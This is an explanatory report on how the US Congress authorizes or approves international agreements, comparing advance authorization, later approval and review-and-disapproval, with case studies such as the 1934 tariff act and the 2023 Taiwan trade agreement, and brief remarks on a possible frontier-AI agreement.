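# Advance authorization or later approval: how Congress controls international agreements, and what this means for AI

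## In what ways can Congress approve an international agreement?

The President negotiates international agreements for the United States. The Constitution sets out one way to approve them, as treaties, which require the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Most agreements are now made in other ways. In the first 50 years under the Constitution, the federal government concluded 60 treaties and 27 other agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 other agreements. These counts appear in a note on The ALI Adviser that introduces part of the American Law Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States (Phase II)*, a summary of US law whose draft the institute's members approved in 2026.

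In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. US law uses the word only for agreements that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. Lawyers call every other binding agreement an executive agreement, because the executive branch concludes it without sending it to the Senate as a treaty. Both kinds are equally binding under international law, but they differ in who in the US government must first agree to them.

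Congress has approved most executive agreements in some sense, but it may have done so decades before anyone wrote the text, after reading the finished text, or only by letting a deadline pass. An agreement on frontier AI (the most capable AI systems) would raise the same choice about when and how Congress approves it.

### The types of agreement

After the President's negotiators sign a treaty, it goes to the Senate. The House of Representatives has no vote. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a study for the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, that senators can attach conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify the treaty. In 1795 the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade in the British West Indies, and Britain ratified the treaty on those terms. The Senate can also take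 no action on a treaty, which then does not bind the United States. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached the Senate in 1994 and still lacked the two-thirds majority it needed when Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, blamed "a small but determined opposition" for the delay.

A congressional-executive agreement rests on a statute or joint resolution that both houses have passed, so it needs no two-thirds vote. The practice began in 1792, when Congress authorized the Postmaster General to make arrangements with foreign postmasters for carrying mail. In 2020, for example, Congress approved the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement on trade by statute. According to a study that The ALI Adviser cites, 88.3 percent of the agreements the United States made between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute.

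Some executive agreements get their authority from an earlier treaty. The security treaty between the United States and Japan provided for later agreements on which country would try American soldiers for crimes, and in 1957 the Supreme Court upheld one of them. The Court reasoned in part that the senators had known of the planned agreement when they consented to the treaty. It is unclear whether the Court would have ruled the same way if they had not known.

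The President can also conclude a sole executive agreement, which rests on the President's own constitutional authority and needs no vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) gives a security agreement with Ukraine as an example. The Supreme Court has accepted this power for settling financial claims against foreign governments, but courts have said little about how far it extends beyond that.

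Finally, the executive branch signs nonbinding instruments, such as memoranda and joint statements, that the parties do not intend to be binding under international law. The United States and Iran signed one, a memorandum of understanding, on June 17, 2026. These instruments can matter a great deal politically, but they do not change anyone's legal rights. The executive branch says that the President can make them without permission from Congress, but members of Congress have disputed the extent of that authority.

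No court has defined which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone there, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question that judges could not decide. That leaves the choice mostly to the executive branch. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its staff manual, lists eight factors for officials to weigh, including past practice, the risks to the nation as a whole, whether the agreement would need new legislation, and the preference of Congress.

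### Before the text, after the text, or by silence

Congressional-executive agreements differ in when Congress acts. According to the State Department manual, the President may conclude an agreement on the basis of existing legislation, subject to legislation that Congress has yet to adopt, or after Congress has not disapproved it within the time allowed.

In **advance authorization**, which lawyers also call *ex ante* authorization, Congress passes a statute that permits agreements of a certain kind, and officials then negotiate, sign and bring into force as many as they like within its terms. When members vote on the statute, they usually cannot know what the agreements will say, and often not which countries will sign. Some of these statutes are very loose, such as the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets the President provide military aid "on such terms and conditions as he may determine"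 (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements (Part II)*, 2023). Others are strict, such as the CLOUD Act of 2018, which authorizes agreements on sharing electronic data only with foreign governments that protect privacy and civil liberties to a standard in the statute. Advance authorization is by far the most common form. *Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway, 2009) put it at roughly 80 percent of all US international legal commitments.

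**Later approval**, or *ex post* approval, comes when the text is complete. The United States and Peru signed a free trade agreement in 2006; the House approved it in November 2007 and the Senate in December. Congress had not yet voted on similar agreements with Colombia and Panama when Hathaway published *Treaties' End* the following spring, and they could not take effect until it approved them. Congress has also used later approval for arms control. In 1972 it passed a joint resolution approving an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic offensive weapons, which the two governments meant to last five years while they worked on a permanent one. Hathaway considers later approval an adequate substitute for a treaty, but says that advance authorization is "not equivalent".

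Under **review and disapproval**, the executive branch sends Congress a negotiated text and must wait for a fixed period. The agreement can then take effect unless Congress has enacted a law against it. The main example is nuclear cooperation agreements under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. As with later approval, members can see the text, but the President doesn't have to assemble a majority for it. Opponents need a majority to pass a law blocking the agreement, and the President can veto it.

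| Form | Order of steps, with those of Congress in bold | What members know when they act | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authorization | **Statute**, negotiation, signature, entry into force | The kind of agreement and the conditions in the statute | Without a statute there is no authority; once there is one, agreements take effect |
| Later approval | Negotiation, signature, submission, **vote in both houses**, President signs the law, entry into force | The full text | The agreement does not take effect |
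| Review and disapproval | **Statute creating the review**, negotiation, signature, submission, **period for a vote to disapprove**, entry into force | At the review, the full text | The agreement takes effect after the waiting period |

Congress can also combine these forms. For trade agreements, it has often set negotiating objectives in advance and promised a quick vote if the President follows them, but waited for the final text before deciding whether to approve it. The CLOUD Act authorizes data agreements in advance but adds a waiting period, so Congress can disapprove each one before it takes effect.

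### Resolutions, vetoes and deadlines

Congress normally approves or disapproves an agreement through a bill or a joint resolution. A **joint resolution** goes to the President after both houses pass it. It has the force of law if the President signs it or if two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. The Constitution requires Congress to send the measure to the President, a step called **presentment**.

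A **concurrent resolution** passes both houses but is not presented to the President, so it lacks the force of law. Congress used to write statutes that let it cancel an executive decision by concurrent resolution, or by a vote of one house. The Supreme Court struck down this power, the **legislative veto**, in 1983 because it skipped presentment. The State Department manual still mentions disapproval by "joint or concurrent resolution", but since that ruling Congress can count only on a joint resolution to block an agreement.

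The Senate also needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on most legislation, so 41 senators can block a measure that a majority supports. Blocking a measure this way is called a **filibuster**. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, so they will still need Republican votes to pass most bills.

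Congress can get around some of this by writing **expedited procedures**, or "fast track", into a statute. These typically give a committee a set number of days to report a resolution, take the resolution away if the committee misses the deadline, and limit debate on the floor, which rules out a filibuster. Leaving out any one element can allow delay or inaction in one or both houses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures*. The special rules also expire after a period set in the statute. Congress can still pass its resolution after that, but only under its regular procedures, as the Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* notes. A resolution of disapproval therefore becomes open to a filibuster at about the time the agreement takes effect.

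### Approving an agreement and carrying it out

Approval does not always give an agreement effect inside the United States. Some treaty provisions, called self-executing, operate as federal law as soon as the treaty is in force. Others need a further statute before a court will enforce them. Mulligan reports that lower courts have required a statute for provisions that spend money, and have suggested that provisions creating crimes or raising taxes need one too, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. For example, the United States signed a treaty with Britain in 1916 to protect birds that migrate between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed the statute against killing and selling them in 1918.

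This distinction does not matter under international law. If the President brings an agreement into force and Congress then refuses to pass the laws or provide the money the agreement requires, the United States is still bound by the agreement and may be in default. Later approval makes this less likely, since Congress can approve the agreement and change domestic law in the same statute, as it did for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. With advance authorization, a vote on implementing laws or funds may be Congress's only vote after seeing the text. That vote gives members some leverage, but not over an agreement that officials can carry out with existing powers and money.

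### Four parts of control

A vote is therefore a poor measure of how much control Congress has over an international agreement. Control includes the power to shape the agreement's terms, to stop it, to see what the governments agreed to, and to change course later, and Congress can have some of these powers without the others.

Members of Congress shape an agreement's terms mostly indirectly, because the Supreme Court has said that only the President negotiates. They can write criteria into an authorizing statute, set objectives, or require officials to certify that an agreement meets certain standards. They can also say during the talks what they would refuse to approve, but that threat is credible only if the agreement needs their approval.

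Congress's power to stop an agreement depends on whether the agreement takes effect if Congress does nothing, and on how many votes Congress needs to act. Congress can also stop an agreement by withholding the funds that the agreement needs.

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, or **Case Act**, originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days after it entered into force, when the United States was already bound. Since September 2023 the Secretary has had to report monthly and include agreements that officials have signed but not yet brought into force. The reports must also explain the legal authority for each agreement and cover nonbinding instruments likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy. A large exception covers nonbinding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the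 intelligence agencies.

Compliance has long been a problem. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, describes a study he did with Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway of almost 30 years of reports. They found late and incomplete reporting, and claims of legal authority that were sometimes "highly doubtful". The new rules have not fully fixed these problems. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that it report more promptly and completely.

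Congress may find it hard to repeal an authorization that it regrets. Repeal takes a new law, and as Hathaway points out, the President can veto it. The President has good reason to do so, since repeal would take away a presidential power. A sunset clause avoids this problem by ending the authorization on a set date unless Congress renews it. The President then needs majority support in Congress to keep the power, although agreements already in force would generally continue.

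## How much power does Congress hand over when it authorizes agreements in advance?

How much power an advance authorization transfers to the President depends partly on the limits Congress writes into the statute and on how freely the executive branch's lawyers later read it.

### From statute to signature

Once Congress has passed the statute, officials at the responsible agency negotiate with their counterparts abroad. For example, a Defense Department official might negotiate an agreement with Mexico for the two countries' forces to supply each other. Such an agreement usually binds the United States as soon as both sides sign it. The officials can consult Congress first, but they usually don't have to.

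The main check before signature is the State Department's internal Circular 175 procedure, named after the 1955 circular that introduced it. No public account of how the procedure works existed, so Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) pieced one together for *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* by interviewing more than a dozen current and former government lawyers.

One example is the 2014 earth science agreement between the United States and Kazakhstan. Suppose the US Geological Survey wants information about Kazakhstan's minerals. Its staff ask the State Department's science bureau how to proceed, and someone there suggests an agreement. The bureau drafts a request for permission to negotiate. A department lawyer adds a memorandum on whether the executive branch can conclude the agreement alone or needs a further vote in the Senate or both houses. An assistant secretary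 can approve a science agreement, but the department's science and treaty lawyers normally have to approve it too. Requests that raise harder questions go to more senior lawyers.

When the text is almost finished, the bureau repeats these steps to get permission to sign. If officials already know roughly what the agreement will contain, they can ask for both permissions at once, and a single request can cover similar agreements with several countries. Reviews also get lighter as similar agreements are repeated. A former department lawyer said in an interview that "the eighteenth science and technology agreement would be pro forma."

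Congress has no formal role in any of this. If an agreement is unusual, a State Department lawyer may phone a lawyer on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to ask about possible concerns. These calls depend on how well the people in the two offices know each other, and several interviewees said this contact broke down during the first Trump administration.

### Narrow and open-ended statutes

The postal statute of 1792 covered only "the reciprocal receipt and delivery of letters and packets", so members of Congress could predict fairly well what an arrangement would contain. Over the next hundred years, Congress passed very few similar statutes. Apart from postal statutes, Hathaway found only ones for naval expeditions to island nations, the annexation of Texas and the resettlement of people freed from slave ships.

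In 1890 Congress let the President negotiate trade agreements on a small set of goods, and the Supreme Court upheld the statute two years later. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 went much further, letting President Franklin Roosevelt negotiate tariff cuts of up to 50 percent on a wide range of goods with no further vote in Congress. Supporters of the act argued that Congress could hardly revise tariffs except upward. In 1930, members had traded votes to protect one another's local industries, and the record tariffs that resulted probably deepened the Great Depression. Within three years of the act's passage, the United States had agreements with sixteen countries.

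Even so, Congress kept a good deal of control. Members knew the largest tariff cut Roosevelt could make. The authority lasted only three years, so he needed a majority to renew it. Congress renewed it in 1937, 1940 and 1943, when members could see how he had used it. Businesses and the public could also present their views to a committee of officials from several departments.

Many later statutes have no such limits. In 1941 the Lend-Lease Act let the President supply allied countries in the Second World War on whatever terms "the President deems satisfactory". After the war, Congress reused the act's structure and some of its wording in foreign aid laws, including the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, which leaves the terms of military aid to the President. As amended, that act runs to 285 pages, and officials often cite it as their authority without naming a section. They have done so for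 agreements on radar data, South Africa's health system and rebuilding Honduras after a hurricane. Congress has also removed time limits. Its 1954 statute on selling surplus crops abroad originally gave the President authority for three years, but later versions have no end date.

The statutes on scientific cooperation are vague in a different way. One gives the Secretary of State "primary responsibility for coordination and oversight" of major science and technology agreements. Another says that the United States should support such agreements when they benefit both sides. Neither expressly authorizes anyone to conclude an agreement.

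Congress still writes tighter authorizations. For example, the Secretary of Defense can make agreements on joint research into military equipment, but the statute specifies which countries are eligible and requires reports to Congress.

### How much of US practice rests on these statutes

In her 2009 article, Hathaway tried to count the agreements Presidents make in this way. No public source gave the legal basis of each agreement, so she worked mainly from a commercial database, which seems to contain about half of the agreements the United States made over the previous century.

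She counted 3,876 agreements that Presidents concluded from 1980 to 2000 without a later vote in Congress, including amendments that the database listed separately, compared with 375 treaties. She found only nine agreements that both houses had approved after seeing the text, though she thought she had probably missed several. The 3,876 agreements covered more than a hundred subjects, and the largest groups were defense (543), trade (359) and scientific cooperation (247).

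Her estimate that Congress had authorized roughly 80 percent of US commitments in advance comes from a smaller set, the 1,747 agreements made between 1990 and 2000. She assumed that agreements with titles such as "memorandum of understanding" or "exchange of notes" rested on the President's own powers, which gave her 375 sole executive agreements, or about 20 percent. She attributed the rest to Congress, mostly through advance authorization.

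This is a rough calculation, as she acknowledges, because an agreement's title is weak evidence of its legal authority. Some statutes, including the one on joint military research, expressly authorize memoranda of understanding. Elsewhere in the article she puts the share of sole executive agreements below 10 percent. But the older study of agreements from 1946 to 1972 found a similar general pattern, which matters more than the exact figure.

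Many of the agreements rested on authority that was already four or five decades old when she wrote. Her list of authorizing statutes cites the Foreign Assistance Act for agreements on defense, debts, economic cooperation, employment and investment. Few of the statutes expire, and most require no more than a report to Congress after an agreement takes effect. The subjects are often routine, as in an agreement on energy-efficiency labels for office equipment that the State Department reported in 2008. But that year it also reported an agreement with China on the safety of drugs and medical devices, and one that gave the Palestinian Authority up to $150 million, twice as much as the year before.

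Hathaway argues that Congress never meant to give up so much. Each statute gave the President a little power and freed members to work on things that would help them win reelection. The combined effect took decades to appear, and by then few members who had voted for the statutes were still in office. For a time Congress kept some control through legislative vetoes. After the Supreme Court held these vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress removed them from many of the statutes but left the President's authority in place.

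She concludes that advance authorization satisfies "the form, but not the function" of cooperation between the branches. An authorizing statute lets the President make agreements that the President could not make alone. It also strengthens the President's position in court, because judges treat presidential power as greatest when Congress has authorized its use. Many scholars think such an agreement can override an earlier statute, though the law on this is unsettled. The agreement has this extra force because Congress has supposedly consented to it, but Congress's only involvement may have been a vote on a general grant of power forty years earlier.

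This argument works best against open-ended statutes with no expiry date. It is less convincing against the 1934 act, under which Congress set how far tariffs could fall and voted again every three years. Hathaway accepts that when Congress tightly limits an authorization, it may have as much power as when it approves a finished agreement, but she treats such statutes as exceptions.

### The authority that officials cite

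In 2009 Hathaway had to guess which law each agreement rested on. For the 2020 study, she and her colleagues could check the State Department's own memos. When the department reports an executive agreement to Congress, it attaches a one-page memo that names the legal authority, but it had kept nearly all of these memos from the public. Hathaway and her colleagues requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and sued the department. Under a settlement, they received 5,689 memos on unclassified agreements from January 1989 to January 2017.

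The memos cited about 1,000 different authorities, mostly statutes. The researchers, with a team of students, spent almost two years grading these authorities by how clearly each one let the executive branch make international agreements. They then classified each memo by the strongest authority it cited.

| Strongest authority cited in the memo | Memos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Express power to conclude international agreements | 2,521 | 44.3% |
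| Power to negotiate agreements, but no express power to conclude them | 411 | 7.2% |
| Power to give aid to foreign countries or do business with them | 695 | 12.2% |
| Power to cooperate or run programs with foreign countries | 693 | 12.2% |
| A statute or other source that gives no plausible power to make agreements | 983 | 17.3% |
| Only the Constitution | 374 | 6.6% |
| No authority at all | 12 | 0.2% |

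Fewer than half of the memos cited a clear power to conclude agreements. In nearly a third, the best authority was a law that approved negotiation, aid or cooperation, and the power to conclude an agreement had to be inferred from it. The memos with the weakest authority often relied on a statute that only describes the Secretary of State's duties. Officials cited that statute 571 times.

The results varied greatly by subject. Officials cited an express power for 83 percent of humanitarian agreements, but for only 13 percent of those on science, space and technology, a category that would probably include an agreement on AI research. For transport and aviation, more than half of the memos cited only laws that do not plausibly grant the power to make agreements.

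The grading may have been slightly generous to the government, because a statute counted as express authority if it permitted any international agreement, even one on a different subject. The researchers compared a random sample of 93 memos from the top group with the agreements themselves. In 76 percent of cases, the express authority did cover the agreement. In most of the others, the mismatch did not matter because the memo also cited a second statute that fitted. But the memo for a 2007 debt agreement with Peru relied on two statutes for countries eligible to borrow from the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, and Peru was not eligible.

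The memos are imperfect evidence, however. Until 2014, analysts in the State Department's treaty office wrote them, and lawyers rarely checked them. A poor citation therefore doesn't prove that an agreement was unlawful. The analyst may have left out a better statute, or the President may have had the power to make the agreement alone. About three-quarters of the memos in the weakest group also cited Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the President's powers. The other 245 did not, and 43 of those covered standard earth-science agreements like the one with Kazakhstan. Nearly all of the 245 date from 2005 or earlier.

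Even with these reservations, the study changes the meaning of the 80 percent estimate. Hathaway complained in 2009 that Congress had authorized too much, too vaguely and too long ago, but it now appears that Congress had not clearly authorized many of the agreements at all.

### Inferring authority from silence

A statute can authorize agreements without saying so, which lawyers call implied authorization. Suppose a statute tells officials to give aid to foreign governments on certain conditions. Officials have to hold the recipients to those conditions, and people who negotiate these agreements say that is hard to do without one, so it is reasonable to infer that Congress expected agreements. The inference is weaker when a statute only encourages cooperation. The Cooperative Threat Reduction Act of 1993, for example, lets the President run programs to help former Soviet states demilitarize.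 It does not expressly authorize agreements, but officials cited it in 202 memos.

The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of reasoning within limits. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, under which the President suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran. The Court found that no statute specifically authorized the suspension, but upheld it because Congress had passed related laws and had long accepted that Presidents could settle such claims. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

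The State Department's lawyers have taken a broader view of the President's authority, though they disagree about how broad it is. Some told Hathaway and colleagues that the President can make an international agreement about anything the President can regulate at home, as long as the agreement is consistent with domestic law. This would make authorization by Congress unnecessary for a great many agreements. The Obama administration used a version of this argument to defend the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, after Senator Ron Wyden and legal scholars objected to an earlier claim that the President could conclude it alone.

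Other lawyers said that more was needed than consistency with domestic law. One described a "three-legged stool" of requirements: the agreement must be consistent with domestic law, Congress must have given some sign that it favors international cooperation on the subject, and Congress must have accepted a consistent past practice.

Past practice is the least reliable of these. Earlier agreements are evidence of Congress's acceptance only if members knew about them. Former congressional staff who had handled the State Department's reports said that they had no time to review them carefully, and none had ever looked up a cited authority to see whether it supported the agreement. An agreement that nobody in Congress noticed can therefore serve as a precedent for the next one.

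Presidents used to be more cautious about reading statutes as permission to make agreements. James Monroe made an arrangement with Britain to limit naval forces on the Great Lakes, relying on an 1815 statute that let him sell or lay up American warships there. He was not sure that this power also allowed him to promise Britain he would use it, so in 1818 he asked the Senate whether he needed its consent. Two-thirds of the senators present voted to approve the arrangement.

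### Why delegate at all?

Congress could not realistically debate every agreement. In 2008 the State Department reported 236 executive agreements. The Senate approved 82 treaties that year, about four times its usual number, so it can approve agreements in bulk when it wants to. But voting on the executive agreements as well would have taken much more time, and later approval would have required the House to vote on them too. The country would probably gain little from votes on minor agreements, such as one on office equipment labels.

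Executive agencies also have more technical expertise than Congress, and they can adjust terms as talks proceed. Hathaway and colleagues accept these reasons for delegation. They mainly propose that the executive branch publish every unclassified agreement within 60 days after it enters into force. They don't propose that Congress review every agreement before it takes effect, because this would slow negotiations and make the President bargain with Congress as well as the foreign government. They found evidence of weak legal authority and poor oversight, but did not try to judge whether the agreements they studied were good policy.

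Delegation may also make American promises more credible. A foreign government has more reason to offer a concession if Congress can't reject the deal afterwards. That must have mattered in 1934, when Congress had recently raised tariffs to record levels. But Hathaway cites the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that too much freedom can weaken a negotiator. If the other side knows that American officials can give way without asking anyone, it may hold out until they do. An official who needs approval from Congress can truthfully say that a concession would never pass.

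These are good reasons to delegate, but they don't justify leaving out limits. Roosevelt's negotiators reached sixteen agreements in three years under a statute that capped tariff cuts and had an expiry date.

### Do other checks replace Congress?

Galbraith (2017), in *From Treaties to International Commitments*, gives a qualified defense of the present system. She agrees that Congress has lost direct control, but argues that administrative law and international law now limit Presidents in ways the framers of the Constitution did not foresee. In her view, a President who avoids Congress is choosing one set of constraints over another. She also thinks the system strikes a reasonable balance between a President who does too much and a Congress that does too little.

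Her main example is the Paris Agreement on climate change. President Obama joined it without asking Congress for specific approval, because Congress would have refused. His negotiators could therefore accept only a text that satisfied their constitutional concerns, and the other countries had to adopt it by consensus. The talks nearly collapsed at the last moment over a single word. The negotiators also had to make sure the executive branch could carry out the agreement under existing law, mainly the Clean Air Act, so the Environmental Protection Agency, which administers the act, became involved in the negotiations.

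These constraints were real, but they gave Congress no control over the agreement. Members who opposed it could not vote on its terms, and Obama did not need to win a vote in Congress to join it. The Clean Air Act restricted what he could promise, but an earlier Congress had written it to deal with air pollution at home. The decision to withdraw from the agreement, which President Trump announced in 2017, was also the President's.

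The Paris example also doesn't carry over well to other kinds of agreement. If an agreement requires new pollution rules, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and defend the final rules in court. An agreement to exchange scientific data or train foreign soldiers may need no new rules, so these checks may never apply. Galbraith acknowledges that the strength of the alternative checks depends heavily on context.

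The State Department's internal clearance should apply more widely, and Galbraith counts it among the ways administrative law shapes agreements. But the interviews from 2020 suggest it is not very dependable. At one point in the early 2000s, the treaty office had only two lawyers. Trade officials claimed a separate procedure let them bypass Circular 175, which State Department lawyers disputed. The lawyers who checked legal authority also disagreed about how much authority an agreement needed.

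Domestic regulations get much more outside scrutiny than most executive agreements. The executive branch rarely publishes an agreement before concluding it, and courts do not routinely review it afterwards. In 2009 Hathaway proposed closing part of this gap by giving the public notice of many proposed agreements and a chance to comment on them. Congress had provided for public comment on tariff agreements in 1934, but most authorizations since then require only a report once the agreement is in force.

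## What does Congress gain and lose by voting after the text is negotiated?

With advance authorization, members of Congress often learn what an agreement contains only after it binds the country. Later approval lets them read it first and reject it if they choose, because it cannot take effect for the United States until both houses pass a measure approving it. But by then the two governments have settled the terms, and changing any of them means negotiating with the other government again.

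### From signature to entry into force

The executive branch negotiates and signs the text. Signing doesn't bind the United States, because an agreement of this kind normally enters into force only after each government has told the other that it has completed its internal procedures. The President then sends the text to Congress, usually with a bill that approves the agreement and makes any changes it requires in US law. Once the bill becomes law, the President notifies the other government, often by exchanging diplomatic notes, and this binds the United States.

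Congress can't conclude an agreement itself, and its vote of approval permits the President to do so but does not require it. Hathaway points out in *Treaties' End* that approving statutes usually authorize the President to exchange notes but do not order it. In 1920 Congress "authorized and directed" President Wilson to notify other governments that the United States was ending certain treaties. Wilson refused, saying Congress had no constitutional power to direct him to do so.

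The best-known examples are free trade agreements, which remove tariffs on most trade between the countries that join. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) counts sixteen that the United States entered into between 1985 and 2020, all with Congress's approval. For all but one, Congress used expedited procedures that ruled out amendments and filibusters. Those procedures lapsed in 2021. Congress has also voted on fisheries agreements, and the Atomic Energy Act requires congressional approval for some nuclear agreements.

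### What Congress can attach to its approval

Members cannot edit the agreement, but they can write the statute that approves it. Hathaway reasons that if Congress can withhold approval altogether, it can also approve on conditions. It can make the President wait until the other country has changed its laws. It can also require reports, limit how courts use the agreement, and restrict the President's freedom to withdraw.

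These conditions do not change the United States' obligations to the other country. If a statute approves an agreement but forbids officials to carry out one of its articles, that article still binds the United States once the agreement is in force. To remove the article, the President has to get the consent of the other government, which can refuse or ask for something in return.

This happened with South Korea, which signed a free trade agreement with the United States in 2007. Opponents argued that it would hurt American carmakers, and there were demands that South Korea open its markets further to American beef and farm products. In 2010 South Korea agreed that the United States could keep its tariffs on Korean cars for longer, and got smaller concessions in return. Congress approved the revised agreement in October 2011.

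### Hathaway's case for later approval

Hathaway proposes that Presidents stop sending most agreements to the Senate as treaties and instead ask both houses to approve the finished text. She mainly compares later approval with the treaty procedure, so some of her arguments are of little help in comparing later approval with advance authorization.

Her first argument is about democratic legitimacy. The treaty procedure excludes the House of Representatives, even though international agreements now cover subjects, such as education and taxation, on which the House helps make domestic law. It also gives a minority in the Senate a lot of power. She calculated in 2008 that senators representing about 8 percent of the population could block a treaty. To reach two-thirds, a President also has to win over senators far from the political center. On one common measure of ideology, the sixty-seventh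 senator in the Congress of 2005 and 2006, counting from the most liberal, was about twice as conservative as the fifty-first.

The filibuster weakens this comparison, as she acknowledges. Without expedited procedures, later approval needs 60 votes in the Senate, only seven fewer than a treaty. Small states also keep their advantage, because they have the same votes in a filibuster. Even so, later approval gives the House a vote, and the seven extra senators a treaty needs can be hard to find in a polarized Senate.

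There is also a case for requiring a larger majority. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Hathaway cites, preferred a vote of both houses but saw some merit in a broader consensus, because an international commitment can limit what later majorities may do. Hathaway replies that the Senate's two-thirds vote does not make treaties especially durable. Presidents have withdrawn from them without asking the Senate, as Jimmy Carter did when he ended a defense treaty with Taiwan.

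She also argues that later approval simplifies implementation. A treaty that needs new domestic laws has to win two-thirds of the Senate and then majorities in both houses for a separate bill. The Senate consented in 1992 to the Basel Convention on trade in hazardous waste, but the United States had still not ratified it in 2008 because Congress had not passed the necessary legislation. With later approval, one statute can both approve an agreement and implement it. The statute also leaves less doubt about whether courts can enforce the commitments, which became a greater concern after the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that several treaty obligations were not enforceable without a statute.

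Hathaway's claim about durability is more controversial. A President may be able to end the international commitment by notifying the other government, but cannot repeal the statute Congress passed to approve it. If that statute set a pollution standard, officials would have to keep enforcing the standard after the withdrawal until Congress changed the law. Congress can also forbid the President to withdraw without a new law allowing it.

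The executive branch sees fewer obstacles to withdrawal. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the President could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement without Congress. It reasoned that Congress had approved an agreement with a withdrawal clause and had not limited its use. The opinion did not address statutes that expressly prohibit withdrawal. Some scholars argue that leaving an agreement should take as much approval from Congress as joining it did, but the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. How durable an agreement is therefore depends heavily on what Congress writes into the approving statute. A statute that changes no domestic law and has no provision on withdrawal gives the other country little extra protection.

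### Delay, holdouts and finished deals

Congress can take years to hold a required vote. The United States and Colombia signed a free trade agreement in 2006, but Congress didn't approve it until October 2011. Hathaway criticizes the treaty procedure because it lets agreements remain in the Senate indefinitely. When she wrote, forty-eight treaties were pending there, the oldest since 1949. But later approval by Congress can also be delayed indefinitely unless a statute forces a vote.

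Delay also gives members a chance to bargain. A group large enough to sustain a filibuster can demand changes to the agreement, or unrelated favors, before allowing a vote. The other government may then have to negotiate twice, first with the President's officials and then, indirectly, with Congress. A government that expects this has a reason to hold back its best offer until the second round. Banning amendments only partly solves the problem. Congress approved the agreement with South Korea under rules that barred amendments, but the two governments had already reopened the text to win support for it.

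Members are also under pressure to approve a finished agreement, because rejecting it means losing the parts they like and embarrassing the President in front of a foreign government. Congress approved all sixteen free trade agreements that the United States joined, but that count doesn't show that Congress accepts whatever it is given, because it leaves out agreements the United States never joined. President Obama signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with eleven other countries in 2016, for example, but Congress never voted on it and the United States never joined. Hathaway similarly points out that the Senate rarely votes down a treaty, partly because Presidents avoid negotiating or submitting treaties they expect it to reject.

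Presidents can also avoid the vote by choosing another kind of agreement. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found 1,225 trade agreements that Congress had not specifically approved. It calls such agreements "hybrid" because officials claim authority for them partly from the Constitution and partly from statutes that may not clearly grant it. They became more common from the 1990s, perhaps partly because trade agreements were hard to get through Congress. In that case, a stricter rule on later approval would give Congress more control only if Presidents could not easily get around it.

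### A vote as a bargaining tool

As Schelling's argument suggests, the need for a vote can help American negotiators refuse concessions, but only if the other government believes that the agreement needs a vote and could lose it. South Korea had good reason to believe both when it accepted the new terms on cars, because the agreement had already waited three years for a vote.

The same uncertainty makes American promises less valuable, because the other government may make difficult concessions and get nothing. Expedited procedures are a compromise. Congress can still reject the agreement, which helps American negotiators, but it promises the other country a prompt vote on the text it signed. An administration that says it doesn't need Congress gives up the bargaining advantage.

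### The Taiwan agreement of 2023

The executive branch began trade talks with Taiwan in 2022 without specific authorization from Congress. The two sides signed the first agreement on June 1, 2023. It covers customs procedures, regulation, licensing for service companies, corruption and small businesses, but does not cut tariffs. The two sides planned further agreements on subjects including farming, labor and digital trade.

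Members of Congress liked the trade agreement with Taiwan but thought it needed their approval, and the administration disagreed. *The United States and Taiwan Sign Trade Agreement and Congress Enacts Law* (American Society of International Law, 2023) describes the dispute as part of a broader disagreement over whether Congress must approve binding trade agreements that do not cut tariffs. In December 2022, a bipartisan group of senators wrote about similar talks with countries in Asia and the Pacific. They argued that the President may need Congress's permission to bind the country to an agreement even if carrying it out requires no new laws, and that the administration was confusing these two questions.

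The administration replied that Congress had already given this authority to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements. The statute it cited gives the office "lead responsibility" for trade negotiations but does not mention concluding agreements. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the statute grants the power to conclude them, since it may only decide which part of the executive branch negotiates. The State Department makes a similar argument when it cites a statute that merely describes the Secretary of State's duties.

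The administration never submitted the Taiwan agreement to Congress, but Congress approved it anyway. The House Ways and Means Committee (2023) said that the agreement required no changes to US law and that Congress had not delegated authority to conclude it. The House passed the bill by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent. Biden signed it on August 7, about ten weeks after the agreement. Later approval can therefore be quick when nobody objects. But a single senator could have blocked unanimous consent, so a disputed agreement would probably have taken much longer.

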